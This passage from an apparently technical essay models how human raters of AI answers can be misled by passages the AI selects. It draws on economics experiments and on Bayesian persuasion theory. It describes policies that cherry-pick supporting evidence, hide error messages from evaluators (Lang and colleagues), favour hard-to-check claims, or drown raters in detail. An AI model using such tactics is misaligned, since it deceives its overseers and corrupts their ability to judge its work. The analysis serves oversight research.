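Suppose the policy retrieves 20 passages for each question. Each passage supports the answer with probability 0.6 if the answer is correct and 0.3 if it is incorrect, independently of the others. The policy shows three supporting passages whenever it has at least three. As in the running example, 30 percent of answers are correct and the rater approves when her posterior is at least 0.5.

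A rater with selection neglect treats the three passages as a random sample. Three random passages would all support the answer with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 if it is right and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is wrong. The ratio is 8, so she multiplies her prior odds of 3/7 by 8 and gets a posterior probability of 24/31, or about 0.77.

A rater who knows the rule asks how often the policy can find three supporting passages among 20. For a wrong answer, the probability that it finds two or fewer is

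0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ + 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸ ≈ 0.035,

so it finds three for about 96 percent of wrong answers. It finds three for practically every right answer. The ratio is now only about 1.04, and her posterior is about 0.31.

Out of 100 answers, the neglectful rater approves all 30 correct ones and about 68 of the 70 wrong ones. Her false approval rate is 96 percent, while the limit for a rater who knows the rule is 43 percent. She gets 32 verdicts right and would have got 70 right by rejecting everything. The informed rater does reject everything under this policy. If either rater could see all 20 passages, she would do best to approve answers that at least ten of them support, and would get about 93 verdicts right.

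The rater can correct for the policy's selection only if they know both that it picks supporting passages and how many passages it picked from, as the table shows.

| Passages retrieved | Right answers with three supporting passages | Wrong answers with three supporting passages | Correct belief after seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 3% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 68% | 16% | 0.64 |
| 7 | 90% | 35% | 0.52 |
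| 10 | 99% | 62% | 0.41 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 96% | 0.31 |

The neglectful rater assigns a probability of 0.77 in every row. A rater who knows about the selection but thinks the policy had five passages to choose from would assign 0.64 and still approve the answer. She would reject it only if she thought the policy had eight or more.

But she doesn't need to be certain of the rule. Suppose she thinks the policy is equally likely to have selected the best three of 20 passages or picked three at random. Her posterior should then be about 0.34, close to that of a rater who knows the rule. Seeing three supporting passages is evidence of selection, because they are expected under selection and fairly surprising under random choice. She should reject the answer if she gives selection more than about an 11 percent chance, so a fairly mild suspicion would protect a rater who updated on it correctly.

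### What people do with selected evidence

Experiments suggest that many people don't work out what a known selection rule implies about the evidence they haven't seen. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side she had guessed, and added others if there were fewer than three. Participants were paid for accuracy. They knew the rule for choosing which numbers to show, and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

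A participant who sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150 can infer that the two missing numbers are both below 100. Each has an expected value of 70, so her best estimate of the average of all six numbers is 110. If she averages only the four she sees, she gets 130. In a comparison group, the source displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number, so both groups had the same information. Estimates in the two groups differed substantially, and those in the first group leaned towards the first number's side of 100.

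Enke's participants tended either to correct fully for selection or not to correct at all. For 60 percent of them, the typical answer matched either the correct estimate or a plain average of the visible numbers. Among participants with a stable pattern, 87 percent did one or the other. The assumption that raters discount selected evidence by some moderate amount would therefore describe few of these participants. For example, if half of all raters believe 0.77 and half believe 0.31, no rater holds the average belief of 0.54.

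Enke then tested whether people neglected the missing numbers because the correction was too hard or because those numbers never came to mind. A simple reminder to pay attention to the numbers they didn't see reduced neglect by about half. Neglect increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the missing ones were as easy to infer as before. Both results suggest that participants often forgot about the missing numbers while they were busy with the visible ones. A rater working through difficult technical passages may likewise forget about the evidence the AI left out.

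*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports the experiment closest to the 20-passage example. Each participant had an urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls with replacement. It showed the participant every red ball but only 10 percent of the blue ones. She then guessed how many balls in the urn were red, and could earn 10 euros if she was right.

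This rule makes every urn look redder than it is. Five draws from an urn with 40 red balls give, on average, two red balls and three blue ones. The participant sees an average of two red balls and 0.3 blue ones, so about 87 percent of the balls she sees are red. Even with only 10 red balls in the urn, slightly more than half of the balls she sees are red.

López-Pérez and colleagues ran three groups of 62 people, who differed only in what they knew about the selection.

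| What participants knew | Share of guesses that named the reddest urn |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That they saw only some of the draws | 53.1% |
| Nothing about missing draws | 56.6% |

Since the three urns were equally likely, an unbiased group should name the reddest one about a third of the time. The group that knew the rule came close to this, so it showed no overall bias towards red, though individual guesses could still be wrong. A general warning made little difference. Developers who told raters only that "the AI chose these passages" would put them in roughly the same position as the group given that warning.

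Participants in all three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence rose over the ten rounds. People who didn't know the rule often saw samples that were nearly all red, although they knew that no urn was more than 60 percent red. This should have made them suspicious, but it didn't lower their confidence. The more reflective participants followed the naive rule more consistently. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people may understand selection but ignore it when they don't know its exact form, because reasoning about many possible rules is too hard.

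Knowing the selection rule was enough for most purposes in the urn task, but many of Enke's participants knew the rule and ignored it. Task difficulty may explain the difference, as López-Pérez and colleagues propose. Enke's participants had to reconstruct the missing numbers and usually worked on two separate averages on the same screen. Correcting for a policy's choice among retrieved passages seems harder than either task, because passages vary in strength and overlap in content.

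Selection neglect also appears when nobody is trying to persuade. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's results. The bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated. One explanation is that players see results only from projects that somebody chose to carry out, so the better others choose, the more the visible results overstate how well the average project would do. By analogy, a rater's neglect should cause larger errors as the AI's policy gets better at finding supporting evidence. In the table of retrieved passages, the neglectful rater's error grows from 0 to 0.46 as the number of passages rises from 3 to 20.

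In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin studied how people withhold information and how others interpret their silence. A sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, and the sender earned more from higher guesses. By the unravelling argument, senders should reveal everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. Instead, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones, and receivers who didn't get repeated feedback were not sceptical enough about silence. An AI that leaves out unfavourable passages could get higher ratings if raters make the same mistake.

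In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego varied senders' power to commit and receivers' ability to verify messages. Theory predicts that commitment makes senders reveal less when messages are verifiable and more when they aren't. Senders responded in these directions, but some responded too weakly, revealing more than predicted when messages were verifiable and less when they weren't. Verifiable evidence therefore helped receivers more in the laboratory than in theory. This is encouraging for systems that enforce verbatim quotation, but the senders were people, and a policy trained to win approvals may not share their reluctance to withhold evidence.

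### Errors that remain when the rule is known

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, told receivers everything the theory assumes they know. In their experiment, 400 online workers each answered 20 questions about two urns. The workers saw the prior probability of each urn and the share of red and blue balls in both. They then saw the colour of one ball and guessed which urn it came from, earning three cents for each correct guess. The contents of the urns correspond to the signal structure, so these workers were in the position of a rater who knows exactly how often the policy shows support for right and wrong answers.

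The prior probability of urn X was 0.4 in one group and 0.2 in the other. Tang and Ho adjusted the contents of the urns so that, after a red ball, the correct posterior took the same values in both groups, from 0.2 to 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, the two groups should have made the same choices, and everyone should have switched to X once the posterior passed 0.5. Instead, workers with the same correct posterior chose differently depending on their prior, and the share choosing X rose gradually rather than jumping at 0.5.

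Tang and Ho fitted a model in which workers distort the posterior and then choose with some randomness. On answers they had not used for fitting, its error was less than half that of a model with Bayesian workers and random guessers. The stakes were small and the task was abstract, so raters who know their subject might do better. But the result shows that telling people the selection rule doesn't guarantee they will apply it.

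Randomness in a rater's verdicts changes what the policy should show her. Without any distortion, the model gives the probability of approval at posterior *p* as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(2*p* − 1))),

where a higher β means more consistent verdicts. Suppose β is 3.5. A posterior of 0.5 then wins approval only half the time, so the best policy in the running example aims for about 0.70. It supports the 30 correct answers and only 13 wrong ones. The rater approves about 36 answers, 12 of them wrong, and gets 82 verdicts right, compared with 70 for a perfectly consistent rater facing the policy that suits her. Tang and Ho saw the same pattern in their data. In the group with the higher prior, the sender would have done best with a red ball that implied a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7.

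Inconsistent raters thus get better evidence, but only from a policy that adjusts to them. A rater who overreacts to evidence does worse. Suppose she squares the likelihood ratio, as if she had received the same evidence twice from independent sources. She reaches a posterior of 0.5 when the correct one is only about 0.40. The policy can get 76 approvals, 46 of them for wrong answers, and she gets 54 verdicts right, fewer than if she had ignored the passages.

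Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang's *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* gives a general method for such cases. As Tang and Ho describe it, the paper identifies a large class of mistaken updating rules for which the concave closure still gives the sender's best payoff. The method works if the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior, because we can then plot the sender's payoff against the correct posterior as usual.

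Selection neglect doesn't fit this description. A rater who neglects selection has a belief of 0.77 whether the three passages come from a pool of three or a pool of 20, so her belief is not a function of the correct posterior. An overreacting rater still trusts a kind of passage less if the policy attaches it to more wrong answers, which limits what the policy can gain. A neglectful rater, like the fixed reward model in the previous section, doesn't make this adjustment, so the policy is limited only by how often it can find passages that convince her.

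### When selection makes evidence more informative

Selected evidence can be more informative than random evidence to a receiver who knows how the sender chose it. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compare the best items from a large sample with the same number of random ones. Which set is more informative depends on how the strength of the evidence varies.

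In the 20-passage example, selection makes even the informed rater less accurate. With three random passages, she would approve only when all three support the answer, and would get about 75 verdicts right. With three selected passages, she gets 70 right, because the AI can find three supporting passages for almost every answer.

Now suppose that passages differ in strength. Strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right answer. The policy shows the strongest of 20 passages. The table compares this with showing a single random passage, again with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5.

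| What the rater sees | Right answers approved, of 30 | Wrong answers approved, of 70 | Right verdicts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random passage | 11 | 6 | 75 |
| The strongest of 20, and she knows it | 22 | 8 | 84 |
| The strongest of 20, and she thinks it is random | 30 | 59 | 41 |

The noise in the strongest of 20 passages is about 1.9 higher on average than the noise in a random passage, but it varies only about half as much. A rater who knows the selection rule can correct for the higher average and is left with a more reliable measure, so selection raises this rater's score by 9. Selection lowers the score of a rater who doesn't know the rule by 34, because this rater takes the higher average as evidence for the answer.

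Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that selection helps an informed receiver when noise is normal, as it is here, and harms her under other distributions. *Communicating with Anecdotes* reached a less favourable conclusion because it compared the most extreme anecdote with a typical one instead of with a random one.

### Ratings based on a partial view

If developers can't teach raters how the policy selects its evidence, they might correct the ratings afterwards. Lang and colleagues set out what this would involve. In their model, an evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what the AI did. The true value of what the AI did is *G*, but her rating reflects *G*obs, the value she expects given her belief. Ordinary RLHF treats her rating as if she had seen everything, so it trains the policy to raise the average of *G*obs instead of the average of *G*.

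When an answer is either right or wrong, we can set *G* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *G*obs is then the rater's posterior probability that it is right. Lang and colleagues show that *G* and *G*obs have the same average if the evaluator knows the policy and is an ideal Bayesian. In this case, that equality is Bayes plausibility. In the 20-passage example, the average of *G* is 0.30, but the neglectful rater's average posterior is about 0.77.

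Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can exploit this gap. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the evaluator by making her overestimate its work more than she would overestimate the best policy's. In overjustification, the policy reduces her underestimation of its work but does worse work as a result. They prove that if each state produces a fixed observation and the truly optimal policy is not optimal under RLHF, any policy that is optimal under RLHF must do at least one of these.

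In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the evaluator, who reads the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator may think that the AI skipped the installation, or that it failed and hid the error. When she considered these explanations equally likely, ordinary RLHF produced a policy that hid errors. In a version where skipping the program was the best choice, but she put a 90 percent chance on hiding, the policy attempted the installation anyway because she would distrust a log that didn't mention it.

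In another example, distrust also caused problems because the evaluator couldn't tell why the log didn't mention a program. The omission could mean either that the program had installed successfully or that the AI had skipped it. A trusting evaluator got a policy that skipped the program, and a distrustful one got a policy that produced a long log she didn't want to read. Similarly, under a distrustful rater, a policy that cites passages would quote sources for claims that nobody doubts, making its answer less useful.

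The correction models what the evaluator believed instead of assuming that she saw everything. If she approved an installation because she thought it had succeeded, the learning system should treat her approval as evidence that she values success, not silent logs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs and choice probabilities they knew exactly. In three of four cases, the corrected method found the best policy and ordinary RLHF did not, although they attributed one of the three successes to luck.

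In the remaining case, the policy still hid errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the AI had suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's ratings would be the same whether or not she minded the suppression. Lang and colleagues use the term ambiguity for cases like this, where many different sets of values would produce the same ratings. More ratings of the same kind can't remove it. In one of their examples, a policy that fits some of the sets of values consistent with the ratings does worse than one from ordinary RLHF. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

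### Modelling what raters believe

The correction requires a description of what each evaluator believes after each thing she might see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that nobody could write this down for a realistic task, and that people don't form beliefs about every detail anyway. They assume instead that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether code is valid, simple or insecure. Her rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present.

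An example of ambiguity is an evaluator who rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since she never believes she is looking at a flaw, her ratings are consistent with any value she might place on one, and a system that learned from them could reward insecure code. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that she does notice solves the problem. If two pieces seem the same to her except for that flaw, the difference between her ratings shows how much she dislikes it. The system can then penalise the flaw she missed, even though she rated that code as if it were safe.

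In general, for an evaluator to provide enough information, combinations of the features she believes she saw must account for everything that can actually happen. She can make many mistakes and still provide enough, as long as she sometimes notices each kind of problem and the developer knows what she believed each time.

Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model's internal representations in place of an explicit list of features. One version of the model would read the full record of what the AI did, and another would stand in for the evaluator's understanding of what she saw. To get the second version, developers might give the model only what the evaluator saw, prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable copy. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. It is unclear, for instance, whether a prompt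 changes the model's internal representations or only its output.

When an AI cites passages, such a correction could recover what the rater values, but there was already little doubt that she wants correct answers. The harder problem is finding out which answers are correct. In the software example, a system with access to the full record can find the hidden error message. But a full record of the policy's search, though it contains the passages the policy left out, may not be enough to determine whether its answer is true. Lang and Forré acknowledge that the model reading the record must be able to recognise features that the evaluator can't, such as whether a mathematical conjecture is true.

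Adding the omitted passages may still be enough to improve accuracy a lot. Suppose developers train a reward model on the three passages the rater saw, then let it score answers using all 20. In the 20-passage example, a rater who treats passages as a random sample gives each one the right weight. A supporting passage doubles the odds that the answer is correct, and an unsupportive one multiplies them by 4/7. She is wrong only about how the three passages were selected. If the reward model learned these weights and applied them to all 20 passages, it would approve 87 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, although the rater would have approved 96 percent of the wrong ones.

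The reward model can learn how much weight to give an unsupportive passage only if raters sometimes see one. Under the policy in the example, about 97 of every 100 answers come with three supporting passages, so the reward model would learn very little about this from ratings of the policy's output. Developers would have to show raters randomly chosen passages for at least some answers. The reward model would also have to extend what it learned from three passages to 20, and real passages often repeat one another, so they aren't independent evidence. Finally, a policy that writes its own search queries, as WebGPT does, can slant the set of 20 before anyone chooses three of them.

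## How much does the option to check protect the rater?

A rater who can't work out how the policy chose its passages may still be able to check whether an answer is right. In the running example, having an easy and reliable check available cuts the number of wrong answers she approves from 30 out of 70 to about 3, without her having to use it. The protection is much weaker if the check can miss errors, and it disappears if the check can confirm only that the quotations are genuine.

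### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the rater can pay a cost *c* to learn whether an answer is right. A right verdict is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, so *c* is the cost of a check as a share of what a right verdict is worth. If checking takes time worth £2, *c* is 0.1 when a right verdict is worth £20 and 0.5 when it is worth £4. A rater whose pay doesn't depend on being right has no financial reason to check.

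At a posterior of *p*, approving gives her *p* on average, rejecting gives 1 − *p*, and checking gives 1 − *c*. She therefore checks when her chance of error without a check is greater than *c*. If *c* is below 0.5, she rejects answers with a posterior below *c*, checks those between *c* and 1 − *c*, and approves the rest without checking. If *c* is 0.5 or more, she never checks.

When she checks an answer, the policy wins approval only if the answer is right. To win approval for a wrong answer, it must raise her posterior to 1 − *c*, which takes the place of the approval threshold *t* in the earlier bounds. The largest share of answers it can get approved is

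μ/(1 − *c*),

and the matching false approval rate is μ*c* / ((1 − μ)(1 − *c*)). These formulas hold for *c* up to 0.5 and a prior below 1 − *c*. The table applies them to the prior of 0.3. Its last column gives the best she could do with no passages at all, after subtracting the cost of any checks.

| Cost of a check | Answers approved, of 100 | False approval rate | Right verdicts, of 100 | Her payoff without passages |
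|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.3 | 4.8% | 96.7 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 42.9 | 18.4% | 87.1 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 42.9% | 70 | 70 |

The option to check can help even a rater who wouldn't use it without seeing any passages. If a check costs 0.4 and she sees no passages, she would reject every answer, because that leaves her with 70, while checking every answer leaves her with 60. But because she can check, the policy must raise her posterior to 0.6 to get her to approve an answer unchecked. It can therefore support only 20 wrong answers instead of 30, and she gets 80 verdicts right.

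The same check protects the rater more when the stakes are higher. If she gains 1 from approving a correct answer, loses 3 from approving a wrong one, and gains nothing from rejecting, she approves without checking only if 3(1 − *p*) is at most *c*. With *c* = 0.3, she needs a posterior of at least 0.9, whereas 0.75 was enough without the option to check, and the number of wrong answers she approves falls from 10 to about 3.

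An easy check also restores some of the protection the rater lost through trust. When 80 of 100 answers were correct and she could not check, she approved all 20 wrong ones. If checking lowers her utility by 0.1, the policy can get only about 9 of them approved. If it lowers her utility by more than 0.2, she again approves all 20, because her chance of error is already smaller than the loss from checking.

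### Checks that deter without taking place

The rater in the table never checks. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (working paper 2021, journal version 2023) show that this holds far beyond the example. Their receiver sees the sender's evidence and can then acquire further information of any kind and precision, at a cost equal to a parameter λ times the expected reduction in her uncertainty.

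Suppose the AI's evidence leaves the rater uncertain enough to investigate. Her investigation will end at one of several beliefs, and at each of these she will want no more information. The AI could produce the same beliefs itself, with the same frequencies and at no cost. She would then act at once, and the AI would get the same payoff as if she had investigated. It therefore never needs to leave the investigation to her, and it can often do better by giving her just enough evidence that investigating is not worthwhile.

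Matysková and Montes also prove that the sender never gains when λ falls and information becomes easier for the receiver to acquire. She then investigates at more beliefs, so the sender can choose from fewer beliefs at which she will act immediately.

One of their examples has the same structure as the rater's choice. A seller wants a buyer to take a record, which is worth 1 to her if it suits her and −1 if it doesn't. The cost is based on Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the buyer stops investigating and buys once her belief reaches

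*e*^(1/λ) / (1 + *e*^(1/λ)).

When λ = 1.5, this belief is about 0.66, and the policy can win at most 45 approvals in 100 from a rater with a prior of 0.3. When λ = 0.5, the belief is 0.88 and the limit is 34. At that λ, settling an even-odds question completely would reduce her payoff by about 0.35. If her only option were a complete check that always reduced her payoff by 0.35, the limit would be 46. A rater who can choose how much to check is harder to persuade because, when she has only a little doubt, she can investigate a little and give up less of her payoff.

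The option to check deters the policy without any actual checking only if the policy is committed. An uncommitted policy that can support any answer would support every answer if the rater approved without checking. She therefore has to check every supported answer that she approves, and the policy gets no more than 30 approvals. If the policy lost as much by getting caught as it gained from an approval, she would have to check only half of them, because supporting a wrong answer would then be as likely to bring the loss as the gain.

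### When a cheaper check leaves her worse off

Matysková and Montes prove that making investigation easier never hurts a receiver who can choose any investigation she likes, provided there are two states and two actions and the sender can gain from persuasion however hard investigation is. It can hurt her when there are more actions.

In this example, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver picks a whole number from −2 to 2. The receiver wants the number to equal twice the state, the sender wants it to equal the state, and each loses the square of the distance between the number and their target. A receiver who knew the state would choose −2 or 2, which is too extreme for the sender. The sender therefore gives the receiver enough evidence to get the sign right most of the time, but not enough to make the receiver choose −2 or 2.

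If the rater can't investigate, the AI can make her 87.5 percent sure of the sign before she would prefer an extreme action, and her expected loss is 2. At λ = 15, the paper's formulas imply that she would start investigating once she was more than 84.4 percent sure, so the AI stops at 84.4 percent and her expected loss rises to 2.25. Her loss reaches about 2.67 as λ falls towards 6. Below 6, she investigates so readily that the AI can't keep her from taking extreme actions, so it reveals everything and her loss drops to 0.

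A policy seeking approval has no such preference for moderation. But Matysková and Montes note that examples of this kind need only two states and three actions, even if the sender cares only about the action. The guarantee therefore does not cover a rating form that adds "unsure" to "approve" and "reject".

Even with two actions, the guarantee fails if the check's accuracy is fixed. In another of their examples, the receiver can pay a fee for a test that gives the right result with a fixed probability. Suppose the rater's check is right 80 percent of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong. She then uses it when her posterior is between 0.2 + *c* and 0.8 − *c*. In the table, her payoff is the number of right verdicts minus the cost of her checks.

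| Cost of a check | Checks made, per 100 answers | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved, of 70 | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 41.5 | 16 | 75 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The rater does worse when a check takes 0.05 off her payoff than when it takes off 0.10. At 0.05, she is willing to check answers that she thinks have only a 25 percent chance of being right. The policy leaves 90 answers at that level, and the check wrongly clears a fifth of the wrong ones among them. At 0.10 this is no longer worthwhile, so the policy goes back to giving her evidence strong enough that she doesn't need to check.

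The passages may also make checking easier by telling her where to look. Matysková and Montes construct a case in which information becomes easier to acquire as the receiver's belief becomes firmer, and the sender does best by giving her a belief at which she still investigates. A link to the source document could likewise lead a rater to check, although whether the policy gains depends on what she is likely to find.

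### The cost of reading the evidence

So far, we have assumed that reading the policy's passages takes the rater no effort. Economists call it rational inattention when people choose how much information to absorb by weighing its value against the effort of absorbing it.

Suppose again that the rater has a threshold of 0.5 and no way to check, but that reading the passages now takes effort, which she values at 0.05 right verdicts per answer. The evidence that won 60 approvals left her no better off than rejecting everything unread, so she will stop reading and the policy will get no approvals. To make reading worthwhile, the policy must give her at least five more right verdicts per 100 answers, so it can support only 25 wrong answers and gets 55 approvals. If she values the effort at 0.1, it can support only 20 wrong answers, and at 0.3 it must reveal everything. Above 0.3, no evidence will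 get her to read.

A higher reading cost therefore makes the evidence better, until the cost is so high that the rater gives up reading. A reliable check, by contrast, helps her more when it costs less. The better evidence benefits a developer who wants accurate ratings, but not the rater, because the cost of reading cancels out her whole gain. If she can also check at a cost of 0.3, the evidence already improves her verdicts by 17 in 100, so a small reading cost changes nothing.

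The protection from checking depends on the rater rejecting answers she doesn't read. If she trusts the policy enough to approve unread answers, it has no incentive to make its evidence worth reading, and it benefits from long or tedious passages that discourage her from reading.

Dall'Ara (2024, revised 2026), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, studies persuasion when the receiver chooses how much attention to give the evidence. She knows how informative the evidence will be when she chooses her effort, which is the probability that she takes it in. She then acts if she expects the state to be better than her alternative. The sender knows neither her alternative nor how burdensome she finds attention. Dall'Ara proves that, if the alternatives follow a distribution with a single peak, the sender can do best by upper censorship, which reveals the exact state when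 it is below some level and otherwise reveals only that it is above that level.

Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rater approves an answer if she expects its quality to be at least 0.7. Under full disclosure, she approves 30 percent of answers. If the policy instead reveals exact quality only for answers below 0.4 and groups the rest together, the group averages 0.7 and she approves all of it, which is 60 percent of answers. Hiding the exact quality of the better answers helps the policy because the excellent ones raise the group's average enough for her to approve the mediocre ones too.

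But the rater gains nothing from such evidence, so she won't read it if reading lowers her payoff at all. If her payoff from approval is quality minus 0.7 and reading subtracts 0.02, the policy has to raise the cutoff to about 0.48 to get her to read, and approvals fall to 52 percent. Dall'Ara proves a similar result for a receiver whose alternative is private. When attention reduces the receiver's payoff slightly, in proportion to her effort, the sender's best upper censorship reveals more than it would without that reduction. He reports that Dong Wei reached the same conclusion in a model with two states.

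Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, model the receiver's effort differently. She decides how closely to read before the message arrives, then forms an imperfect impression of it. Her effort depends on how much that impression reveals about the message, including details unrelated to the state, so following irrelevant detail also takes effort. She also makes mistakes, so the sender can't recommend an action and expect her to take it.

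If the sender and the rater want the same thing, simple messages help the rater avoid mistakes. Bloedel and Segal ask whether an employee should give the boss all the details or an executive summary. In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2021), the later version of their work, a well-meaning sender tells the rater when little is at stake and otherwise sends one message covering both medium and high stakes. The rater reads that message more carefully than she would if it covered only medium stakes.

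A sender who wants a particular action regardless of the state may instead give detailed information about cases in which his interests conflict with the receiver's, because an inattentive receiver makes more mistakes when she has more to tell apart. For example, an AI could support a wrong answer with a dense set of technical extracts that the rater only skims. The sender must still attract the receiver's attention, though, and Bloedel and Segal find that higher attention costs tend to make disclosure more informative overall. When there are only two states, a sender who wants one action reveals more than he would to a fully attentive receiver, because he needs to attract her attention. Detail is therefore a danger mainly when answers can be wrong in many ways or to many degrees.

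A sender with good intentions may still leave things out. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, study a sender who wants the receiver to make good decisions but gives no weight to her cost of attention. In their example, a teacher prepares a student for questions whose answers are true, false or uncertain. At intermediate attention costs, the teacher does best by withholding some distinctions so that the student concentrates on the others. With two states there is only one distinction to learn, so full disclosure is always best. They model the cost of learning about the world from available data, while Bloedel and Segal model the cost of deciphering what someone has said. A rater may face both costs, because she has to understand the passages and then decide what they imply about the answer.

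### Genuine quotations and missing passages

Raters can check whether a quotation appears in its source and whether the policy left out passages that contradict the answer. Software can do the first check almost instantly, and GopherCite's output constraint already guarantees that its quotations appear in their sources. The second check takes much longer, because the rater has to read the rest of the document and perhaps other documents too. Doctors face a similar problem when drug companies market to them. The companies are not allowed to falsify facts, but they can make the most favourable evidence stand out. Jain and Whitmeyer (2019), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's published research relevant to general practice.

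If every quotation is genuine, checking them doesn't change the rater's posterior, because she would get the same confirmation whether the answer was right or wrong. But in the example with 20 passages, reading the 17 that the policy left out would raise an informed rater's score from 70 right verdicts to about 93, so reading them is worth about 0.23 of a right verdict per answer to her.

In the next table, the rater from the running example has one kind of check available at a time. As before, her payoff is net of any checks she makes, and here each one lowers it by 0.1. A search never turns up a convincing objection to a correct answer, and the policy has no information about which wrong answers a search would expose.

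| What the check can reveal | Answers approved, of 100 | Wrong answers approved, of 70 | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the quotation is genuine (it always is) | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| An omitted contrary passage, for half of wrong answers | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70 |
| The same, for 90 percent of wrong answers | 38.7 | 8.7 | 83 |
| The same, for every wrong answer | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |

In the first row, the outcome is the same as with no check, and would be even if checking took no effort. In the second row, the policy doesn't deter the rater from searching, because that would require raising her posterior to 0.8 and would yield only 37.5 approvals. Instead, it supports 45 wrong answers along with the 30 correct ones, which leaves her just willing to search. She searches all 75, finds 22.5 of the errors, and approves the other 52.5. Searching improves her verdicts by 7.5, but the effort it takes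 exactly offsets that gain. A search protects her well only if it is thorough as well as easy.

Checking that quotations are real still helps against a policy that might invent them. In the earlier example where only 20 percent of wrong answers had convincing genuine passages to support them, ruling out invented quotations cuts the number of wrong answers approved from 30 to 14. Checking has almost no effect when the sources contain enough support for nearly every wrong answer.

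Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, model a sender who gathers evidence and can pay a third party to certify it. They find that the receiver does best when certification has a positive cost, and that she always prefers not to observe how the sender gathers evidence. Both results assume that she draws the right conclusion when the sender certifies nothing. The experiments in which people were too trusting of silence suggest that raters might not, so the results are weak grounds for hiding a policy's search from them.

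### When the protection fails

A rater decides whether to check based on her own estimate of the chance of error. Selection neglect makes that estimate too low, and she sees less reason to check as the selected evidence looks better. Suppose a perfect check costs 0.25 in the 20-passage example. A rater who knows the selection rule gives a supported answer a 0.31 probability of being correct, so she checks it. A rater with selection neglect gives it 0.77 and approves it unchecked, because she sees only a 23 percent chance of error when the true chance is about 69 percent.

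The option to check also fails to protect the rater if the policy can predict what a check will find. For example, a policy can learn to write programs that pass the tests raters usually write. Suppose raters always read the paragraph around a quotation, and this would expose 35 of the 70 wrong answers. If the policy learns which 35, it can support 30 of the other 35 instead. It still gets 60 approvals, and the raters' checks find no errors. In the table, a search that could expose the same share of errors limited the policy to 22.5 wrong approvals, because the policy couldn't predict which errors the search would catch.

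The policy may also learn to prefer claims that are hard to check. In the running example, it can get 60 approvals in 100 when a check costs the rater 0.5, but only 33 when a check costs 0.1. If it can choose between an answer based on a short public document and one based on a long technical report, training on approval will favour the second when the evidence for both looks equally good.

Most of the policy's training score comes from a reward model, which may have no way to check anything. Suppose raters check 60 supported answers and approve only the 30 that are correct. If the right and wrong answers look alike, a reward model fitted to these ratings will give every supported answer about 0.5 and every unsupported one 0. The checks halve the score for a supported answer, but adding support still raises an answer's score. A policy trained against this reward model will therefore also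 support the 40 wrong answers it had left unsupported, and its average score will rise from 0.30 to 0.50. To make the threat of a check effective during training, the developer would have to give the reward model the omitted passages or let it search for them, and that search would have the same limits as the rater's.

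## What happens when many raters with different priors are pooled?

The limits so far apply to a single rater, but developers combine ratings from many people into one score. If a majority decides, the policy has to persuade only the rater in the middle of the pool. If the score is an average, the policy can do better by persuading the most sceptical rater too, but only if her demands are moderate and enough raters share them.

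### Why raters disagree and how developers combine them

Raters' priors differ for several reasons. A chemist may know that the AI often gets reactions wrong, while a colleague has mostly seen it answer easier questions well. Some raters trust AI systems more than others do. Raters also hold views on the subject, so an answer that fits a rater's politics may seem likely to be correct before she reads any evidence. Expertise can also help a rater spot errors in particular answers, but that is extra information rather than a different prior, so the examples leave it out.

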